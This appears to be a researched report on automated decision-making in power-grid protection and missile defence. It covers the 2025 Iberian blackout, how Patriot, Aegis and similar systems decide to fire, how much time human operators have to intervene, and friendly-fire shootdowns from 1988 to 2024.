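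On 28 April 2025, wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity. Bialek (2026) notes in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that only ten conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power to steady the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where much of the solar power was. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical ratio of 0.203, a 500 MW drop in output removes about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption, which raises the voltage.

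Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, first within Iberia and then between Iberia and eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and changing the settings of a direct-current link. The swings died down, but the lines now carried less power and the voltage rose. At about 12:26 Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ordered another conventional power station to start. Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout* says this would have taken an hour and a half.

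At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, the main transmission voltages were below 420 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit of 435. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones also cut back or disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official European investigation, describes what happened next.

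| Time | Seconds after first major trip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
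| 12:33:21 | 24 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The Iberian grid collapses |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so disconnecting them pushed the voltage up elsewhere. That tripped more plants, which removed more absorption. Some plants' protection was set to trip below the required limits, or to trip instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Other relays measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the transmission voltage is acceptable. Transformers can correct the difference by changing their ratio, but each step typically follows a delay of 30 to 120 seconds, and the cascade took less time than that.

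Spain's operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of this capacity was connected. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down, and they had to decide to reconnect them and then send the command manually. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Instructions to renewable plants were slower still. Morão points out that Red Eléctrica emailed them and gave plants a few days to comply, whereas Portugal's operator sent settings directly to solar plants over SCADA.

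### Why load shedding did not help

By 12:33:21 the frequency in Iberia had fallen to 48.0 hertz, according to ENTSO-E (2025), and relays were disconnecting customers as planned. On a grid that is only short of power, this brings demand back into line with supply. But these customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and without their demand the lines were more lightly loaded. Bialek concludes that disconnecting them tended to raise the voltage further, when high voltage was already causing generators to disconnect.

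The extent of the harm this did is uncertain. Load shedding started only when Iberia was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, so it probably did not change the outcome. Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged that its defence systems could not isolate this kind of incident. Portugal fared no better once the frequency collapsed, even though none of its generators had tripped during the earlier rise in voltage.

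*Anatomy of a Blackout* (Power Magazine, 2026) summarises the panel's simulations, which indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning mass in the generators, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept Iberia synchronised. The panel recommended that renewable plants respond to voltage automatically and that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. It also recommended that Spain adopt the European ceiling of 420 kilovolts, that generators' protection settings be checked, and that defence plans react to fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary. *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (Enlit, 2026) reports Red Eléctrica's reply that it "did not fail" and that many of the changes were already under way.

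The panel therefore wanted less human involvement with the reactors. That is a sensible response to Spain's failure, because the operators there had working screens but almost no time. It would have done little for Ohio, where the operators had more than an hour but lacked information. Spain's operators also had incomplete information, since they could not see most rooftop solar panels or the voltages at many plants' relays, and the transmission voltages they could see looked acceptable.

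### Testing the rules together

Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line, and disconnecting a solar plant protects the plant from excess voltage. In both blackouts, these disconnections strained neighbouring equipment until its relays tripped too. In Spain, some protection settings were faulty even for the equipment they protected, but the procedure for damping the swings worked and load shedding worked as designed. Even a correctly set relay could add to the cascade.

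Engineers can look for such combinations in advance. Albustami and Taha divide the voltage rise that one trip would cause at another plant's relay by the margin left before that relay trips. If losing one plant would raise the voltage at its neighbour by 3 kilovolts, and the neighbour's relay would trip after a rise of 2 kilovolts, the ratio is 1.5. At a ratio of 1 or more, the second plant will trip too if the voltage stays high for longer than the relay's delay. The method then adds the second plant's effect and repeats the calculation for the remaining plants, accounting for any voltage controls fast enough to intervene.

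In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' time window. On a real grid, it would need the relay settings and local voltages of thousands of plants, data that control rooms often lack. If the data are too poor to establish a safe margin for a plant, the method does not certify that plant as safe.

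## How a missile defence system decides to fire

A relay on a power line compares a measurement with a limit, but a missile defence system must interpret radar echoes before it can apply a rule. Its computer must work out which echoes come from the same object, what the object is and where it is heading. The rules for launching are still fixed, and people choose most of the settings before the first target appears.

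The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the whole engagement sequence for Patriot. The Army has upgraded the missiles and software several times since, so some details will have changed. A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station, the only part with a crew inside during a battle. One operator starts and monitors engagements, while another makes sure the battery does not attack friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters coordinates up to six batteries.

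| Step | What the computer works out | What people set beforehand | What a person can do at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether there is an object | Search sectors, terrain map | Narrow the search, switch off the radar |
| Tracking | Position, speed and heading | The radar's own location and alignment | Drop a track, help to sort out jamming |
| Classification and identification | Type of object; friend, unknown or hostile | Scoring criteria, flight corridors, restricted areas | Overrule the label |
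| Threat ranking | Which defended place is in danger, and how soon | The places to defend and their priorities | Engage targets in a different order |
| Weapon assignment | Launcher, launch time and intercept point | Missile reserves, minimum delay before an automatic launch | Order or hold an engagement |
| Launch and guidance | Steering commands | The type of missile on each launcher | Abort the missile |

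### From echoes to a label

Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, defines a track as everything the system knows about one object. Radar measurements contain errors, so the computer predicts where the object should be, compares that with the next measurement and settles on a point in between:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the computer expects an aircraft at 10,000 metres and the radar measures 10,100, a gain of 0.2 gives an estimate of 10,020 metres and a gain of 0.8 gives 10,080. A low gain smooths out random errors but reacts slowly when the target turns, while a high gain follows the turn more closely but also follows the errors. According to Bath, most combat systems use both, with heavy smoothing to predict an intercept well ahead and light smoothing for immediate jobs such as handing the target over to a missile's own seeker.

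Smoothing does not help if the computer attaches an echo to the wrong track, which can happen when objects fly close together. Everything later in the sequence depends on the track, including what the operator sees on the screen.

The computer then classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or debris, and identifies whose it is. Patriot identifies an object by adding up points. The object gains points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and loses them for suspicious behaviour, such as jamming the radar or flying through a prohibited area. The computer recalculates the score every few seconds. The real values are secret, but suppose that keeping to the corridor earns 30 points, jamming costs 50, and an object scoring −40 or lower is marked hostile. A jamming aircraft inside the corridor scores −20 and is marked unknown. If it leaves the corridor,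 it loses the 30 points and is marked hostile at −50, even though only its position has changed.

Crews can choose among three complete sets of points, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the points for a single criterion. They can also stop the computer from treating certain behaviour as hostile. Operators can relabel a track by hand, but the system overrides them if the aircraft gives a valid encrypted reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge used to recognise friendly aircraft. The system then labels the track a "true friend" whatever its score, though an operator can revoke that label afterwards.

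### Which target, and when

Whether the computer may attack a track automatically depends on the track's label and on the weapons control status, which commanders set for the whole area or for parts of it. Under "weapons free" the computer may attack unknown tracks as well as hostile ones. Under "weapons tight" it may attack only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it may attack nothing, though an operator can still attack a hostile track manually. Changing the status from tight to free therefore exposes every unidentified aircraft in the area to automatic attack.

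For each eligible target, the computer calculates how long the battery can wait:

time to last launch = target's time to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time

If a missile will reach an airfield in 60 seconds and the interceptor needs 25, the battery has 35 seconds left to launch. The computer ranks targets mainly by the importance of the place they threaten, moves urgent ones up, and recalculates once a second. But the list on the operator's screen keeps its old order until the operator presses a button to refresh it. A blinking track number is the only sign that the order is out of date.

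When a target's turn comes, the computer picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the interceptor and sends a last IFF challenge. A valid encrypted reply cancels the engagement. If the IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips the challenge and continues the engagement.

After launch, the radar tracks the interceptor and the computer steers it towards the target. Near the target, the older Patriot missiles pick up radar energy reflected from it and send their measurements to the ground, where the computer calculates the final corrections. The newer PAC-3 missile has a more accurate seeker and destroys a warhead by hitting it, as the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* explains. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) notes that an operator can still abort a missile in flight. According to the 1987 manual, switching off the radar's transmissions also destroys every missile the battery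 has in the air, but leaves the crew without radar tracks.

If the computer finds no evidence of a kill after a set time, it records a miss and considers the target again.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's operator orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer launches at the end of a countdown unless the operator vetoes it. The time available for a veto depends partly on a setting called the operator override time, the minimum time a target must stay on the list before launch. The 1987 manual allows settings from 0 to 30 seconds. At zero, the computer could launch almost as soon as a target joined the list, leaving the crew little to do except abort the missile.

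John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars*. He describes semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on the earlier Hawk system, and automatic mode as completely different. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic for automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard's.

Safeguard, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Once people gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and other traffic, where the computer is much more likely to misidentify an object.

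Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", where operators can influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement without taking over from it. The manual lists more controls than this suggests. A crew can put an area on hold during a battle, or choose weapons tight so that unknown tracks need a manual decision. But these settings rely on each track's label, which the computer has usually assigned, so a friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile gets no extra scrutiny under weapons tight. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders who wanted a second look had crews keep their launchers on standby, a workaround that supports Hawley's point.

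Hawley's account and the manual also differ on how the Army meant crews to use the system. According to Hawley, the guidance when Patriot was introduced in 1984 was not to use automatic mode, after early studies had found it unsuitable against conventional aircraft. The February 1987 manual calls automatic the preferred mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The policy may have changed in those three years. The two accounts differ less on ballistic missiles, since Hawley accepts that those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to direct each step.

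### Ships, guns and rockets

Aegis, the main air-defence system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its automatic responses depend on "doctrine", a set of if-then rules that the commander can write and activate. A simplified rule might be to engage any track that is not friendly, is flying below 50 metres, is approaching faster than 250 metres a second and is within 20 kilometres. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' manuals, refers to crews inserting doctrine manually "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

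Rules like this allow finer control than a single switch for the whole battery. A captain could activate one for low-flying missiles while still requiring approval to fire at anything higher, and could deactivate it near a civilian air route. The difficult part is imagining beforehand everything that might meet the four conditions. Bath noted in 2020 that intelligence about a likely attack reached the system mainly through such rules, and that combat systems did little to combine it numerically with their own radar data.

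Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last defence. It has its own search and tracking radars, and in automatic mode it fires at objects whose speed and course make them a threat to the ship. It does not check identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile covers in 5 seconds at 300 metres a second and in less than 2 seconds at 900 metres a second. The crew can stop it from firing, but their most important decision is whether to put it in automatic mode when friendly aircraft are nearby.

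Israel's Iron Dome also holds fire if its computer estimates that a rocket will land outside the areas people have marked for defence. It can make this estimate because most of the short-range rockets it defends against are unguided. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres a second that is about 9.2 kilometres. An error of 1 per cent in the speed moves the predicted landing point by about 180 metres, so the marked area needs a margin. Widening the margin lets fewer rockets land on houses but wastes more interceptors on rockets that would have hit fields.

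*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* says Iron Dome has a "completely autonomous defensive mode". People use "autonomous" loosely, so Iron Dome's crews may still have a veto.

### Ninety-two seconds

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres and the usual bending of radar waves in the air, the distance in kilometres is roughly:

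4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. From that distance, the missile reaches the ship in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 31 seconds at 900.

Much of that time is not available for a decision. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to establish and classify the track and 5 seconds to prepare and launch an interceptor, which flies at an average of 1,000 metres a second. Suppose also that the crew wants to hit the incoming missile at least 5 kilometres away. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship.

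| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 92 | 31 |
| Final 5 km | −17 | −6 |
| Tracking and classification | −10 | −10 |
| Launch preparation | −5 | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 | −5 |
| Left for a decision | 55 | 5 |

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, estimated that a Patriot crew took 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target. A ship's crew that took 10 seconds per target could approve five shots in sequence against missiles travelling at 300 metres a second, so if six missiles appeared together, the sixth approval would come too late. Against missiles faster than about 750 metres a second, the crew could not approve any shot in time.

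The operator has longer to veto an engagement, because the computer can prepare and launch the interceptor while the operator is still checking. Against the faster missile, an automatic system that fires as soon as it has a track gives the operator about 12 seconds to stop the engagement, 7 of them after launch. That is barely enough time to examine one track. With five missiles on the screen, the operator has less than 3 seconds for each and can do little more than stop all the engagements or none. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase sets no minimum time.

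Even when there is time for the crew to approve a shot, waiting for approval can leave the ship with fewer chances to intercept the missile. If a single missile approaches at 300 metres a second and the ship needs 3 seconds to judge each result before preparing the next shot, a ship that fires immediately can make three successive attempts. If the crew takes 20 seconds to approve the first shot, the ship can make only two.

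Better sensors can give people, as well as machines, more time to decide. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, or 13 minutes away at the slower speed. Bath notes that ships can use other platforms' sensors, and that with this support the Navy's SM-6 missile can attack targets beyond the ship's horizon. The network that shares this data has to deliver the track accurately and with little delay, which is a hard engineering problem.

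A ballistic missile leaves defenders more time than a fast sea-skimming missile, but still not much. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud, and his estimates for detecting the launch, identifying the target and preparing the interceptor add up to 50 to 100 seconds. A crew might be able to approve one shot in the time available, but approving shots against several missiles arriving together would be much harder.

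### When many missiles arrive together

Hawley calls for a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which the attacker sends more missiles than the defenders can handle. He warns that operators who supervise too closely, and do not let the computer act quickly enough, can also be a danger. The equipment also limits the defence. Patriot's radar can guide only a limited number of interceptors at a time. If a target has to be engaged within 8 seconds but the radar will not be free for 10, the computer cancels the engagement. When the battalion's computer has more tracks than it can store, it starts dropping the least threatening ones.

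Bath gives a simple formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid. If N missiles attack, the defence has L layers, and each layer has a probability p of destroying any missile that reaches it, then:

probability of destroying them all = [1 − (1 − p)ᴸ]ᴺ

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one layer stops a particular missile. With p at 0.7, the results are:

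| Layers of defence | 5 missiles | 20 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 62% | 15% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |

Even three layers let at least one of 20 missiles through about four times in ten. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, the same assumption that exaggerates the benefit of a second trip in a chemical plant. Bath therefore recommends a different technology in each layer, such as missiles followed by jamming. If the layers share the same track, one mistaken identification could defeat them all. The formula also assumes that every layer has enough time and ammunition to engage every missile, which a saturation attack is meant to prevent.

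Saving ammunition is part of the firing decision. Patriot crews can reserve missiles for more important targets. The computer enforces this reserve in automatic mode, but the operator has to remember it in semi-automatic mode.

### Golden Dome and AI

Golden Dome is a planned US system to defend the whole country against missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion and that the total cost through 2035 would be about $185 billion. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) also describes a coalition of companies building the command-and-control system, but does not mention AI or who would authorise a shot.

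Others have discussed AI more readily, mostly as a future capability. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the Army officer in charge of missile programmes wanted AI and more autonomy to reduce the number of people needed to run Golden Dome. Defense One (2025) reported that officials raised the idea of "AI-enabled fire control" that August without explaining what it would do. An executive at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton suggested that it could move people from in the loop to on the loop. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as decision support for operators with too much information to process. These are aims and sales pitches, and none describes a fielded system in which a machine-learning model orders a launch.

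Defense One notes that target warning already has some AI elements, but does not link them to a launch decision. Automatic firing, however, is decades old and well documented. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* lists Aegis and Phalanx as able to defend ships automatically, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds Patriot. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis follow rules and settings that people entered beforehand.

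The pressure to automate Golden Dome would be strongest in the boost phase, while an attacking missile's engines are still burning. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) puts the time to decide and intercept at about three minutes. It expects AI to play some part, but calls any account of that role somewhat speculative. An orbiting interceptor that averages 6 kilometres a second covers 1,080 kilometres in three minutes, but only 720 if people spend the first minute deciding. That delay shrinks the area it can defend by more than half, so the same coverage would need about 2.25 times as many interceptors in orbit, at greater cost.

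A designer who wants to keep that minute for people has to plan for it before buying the satellites. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues more broadly that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the government should certify the design before awarding a contract. Patriot only partly supports this argument, because the Army later changed its training and added checks on decisions to fire. But in 2017 Hawley still described the all-or-none automatic mode as the system's main problem.

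## Air defence errors: friendly and civilian aircraft shot down

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot's automatic mode only partly explains these errors, because a crew chose to fire at the first aircraft. People also decided to fire the missiles that destroyed two airliners, one in 1988 and one in 2020, and to fire in 2024, when a US cruiser shot down a jet from the carrier it was protecting.

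### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen wrongly showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

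Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered the many types available worldwide. They were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A valid encrypted reply to the battery's IFF challenge would have prevented the launch. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the navigator later checked the switches, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The IFF had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but the crew could not follow it without knowing that theirs had failed.

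Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode despite the fault.

The missing IFF reply also counted against the Tornado twice. Patriot's computer used it as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew's own IFF check then got no reply either. The check seemed to be independent evidence but depended on the same broken equipment, much as the alarms at Buncefield depended on a stuck gauge.

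The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that its computer fired without people. A better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

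The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous.

### The F/A-18

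After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept launchers on standby as a precaution, but this failed on 2 April 2003. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot's radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

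Because of the standby arrangement, the order to get ready was the last human decision before a launch, but the person giving it did not realise this. A separate "fire" command would have kept the order to prepare distinct from the approval to launch.

Other accounts of the radar track differ. According to a US Central Command summary reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an incoming missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures. If two batteries reported the same missile, each report could easily have seemed to confirm the other. The summary did not explain the misidentification, although Central Command had taken more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

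An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army designed Patriot around its operators, gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent, which is the two mistaken engagements as a share of all 11. With so few engagements, the rate is very sensitive to chance, and one fewer mistaken engagement would have made it 10 per cent.

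The risk to each flight was far lower. The Defense Science Board (2005) put coalition flights at 41,000, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,500. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, and at that ratio even a very rare error accounts for a large share of engagements. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would still have killed three people but would have made up only 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2 per cent.

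The figure also leaves out a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, and the figure excludes these too.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found serious weaknesses in how the system handled friendly aircraft. Encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace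 with many friendly aircraft. It recommended safe return corridors and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the operators, whose job he described in his email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team found that earlier tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training had not included warnings about it. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

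Much of the crews' trust dated from the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to perform very well against Iraqi Scud missiles, but some of that success was false. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes Patriots reacting to false targets from 18 January 1991, two days before the first real ballistic missile attack in the Kuwait theatre. One wartime Army document recorded the 18 January events as a successful Scud interception. Patriot soldiers had no role in firing decisions at the time, though units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

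After the war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this kind of reliance on automation, but says he failed to persuade the people developing Patriot and its training. He now describes an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", whichever mode is selected.

After the 2003 losses, the Army taught crews to question the computer's labels, but it did not lengthen training much. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

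### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy gives its operators a larger role in similar decisions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has comparable automatic modes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis, the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, and they could do so by hand even in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that rules and training favoured the computer's judgement in the Army and the sailors' judgement in the Navy. They also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. Hawley reports that the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so the Tornado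 shootdown is more likely to be one of these incidents.

The Navy's distrust of its equipment did not always make it slower to fire. A 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns sailors that IFF may be faulty and tells them to get more aircraft to check a contact that does not reply. If there is too little time for that, they must assume the contact is an enemy. An aircraft with a broken IFF set would therefore be most at risk during an attack, when the crew had little time to check.

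The comparison explains how two services could use similar machines differently, but it cannot show which approach is safer. It relies on written doctrine and a handful of accidents, including one in which an Aegis ship shot down an airliner. The services also defend different places against different threats.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and, on the captain's orders, fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

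Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, noted that the large displays did not show altitude. A sailor had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A crew member also reported a military IFF code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, although Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian one.

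The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, several times as long as the Tornado's attackers had. But Kahn and colleagues point to the stress of the gunfight and to intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw as one. They might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the computer's altitude readings more. The Tornado case was different, because greater distrust of Patriot's label might have prevented that loss.

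### Ukraine International Flight 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Its air defence crews were expecting retaliation, but civilian flights were still leaving Tehran.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew of a short-range missile launcher had moved it and failed to realign its radar with north. The direction shown for every target was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner to the south-east of the launcher appeared to be in the south-west, on a course towards Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the approval his procedures required, and launched a second missile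 about half a minute later.

A Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide whether to fire. The rules required a second person's approval, but the launcher could fire without it, so the safeguard depended on the operator following the rules. Canadian government investigators found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but they held its authorities responsible for the conditions that made the mistake possible, including the decision to leave the airspace open.

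### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and a missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

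The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had attacked the carrier group that night. Gettysburg had suffered repeated faults in its IFF equipment and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF had failed, and some believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles.

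As with the Tornado, people took the lack of a signal from faulty IFF equipment as information about the aircraft, but this time the faults were on the ship. Navy officials later found the problem on ships across the fleet, and they have spent more than $55 million correcting this and other Aegis defects.

Investigators nevertheless concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available and "neither responsible nor prudent". Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

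The order to cease fire also came too late. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the battle watch did not give the order for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

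### Investigations still open

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026 while Iran was attacking the country with missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. According to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* later relayed a report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired all three missiles. If that report is right, the case involved a pilot's decision, not an automatic ground battery.

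On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the finding is preliminary and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

Investigators are also examining an Azerbaijan Airlines crash that killed 38 people in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024. According to TRT World's *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash* (2025), their interim report attributes the damage to fragments, presumably from a warhead, but does not establish the fragments' origin. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026) says that preliminary findings point to a Russian Pantsir air-defence system. The system's operating mode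 and its crew's role remain unknown.

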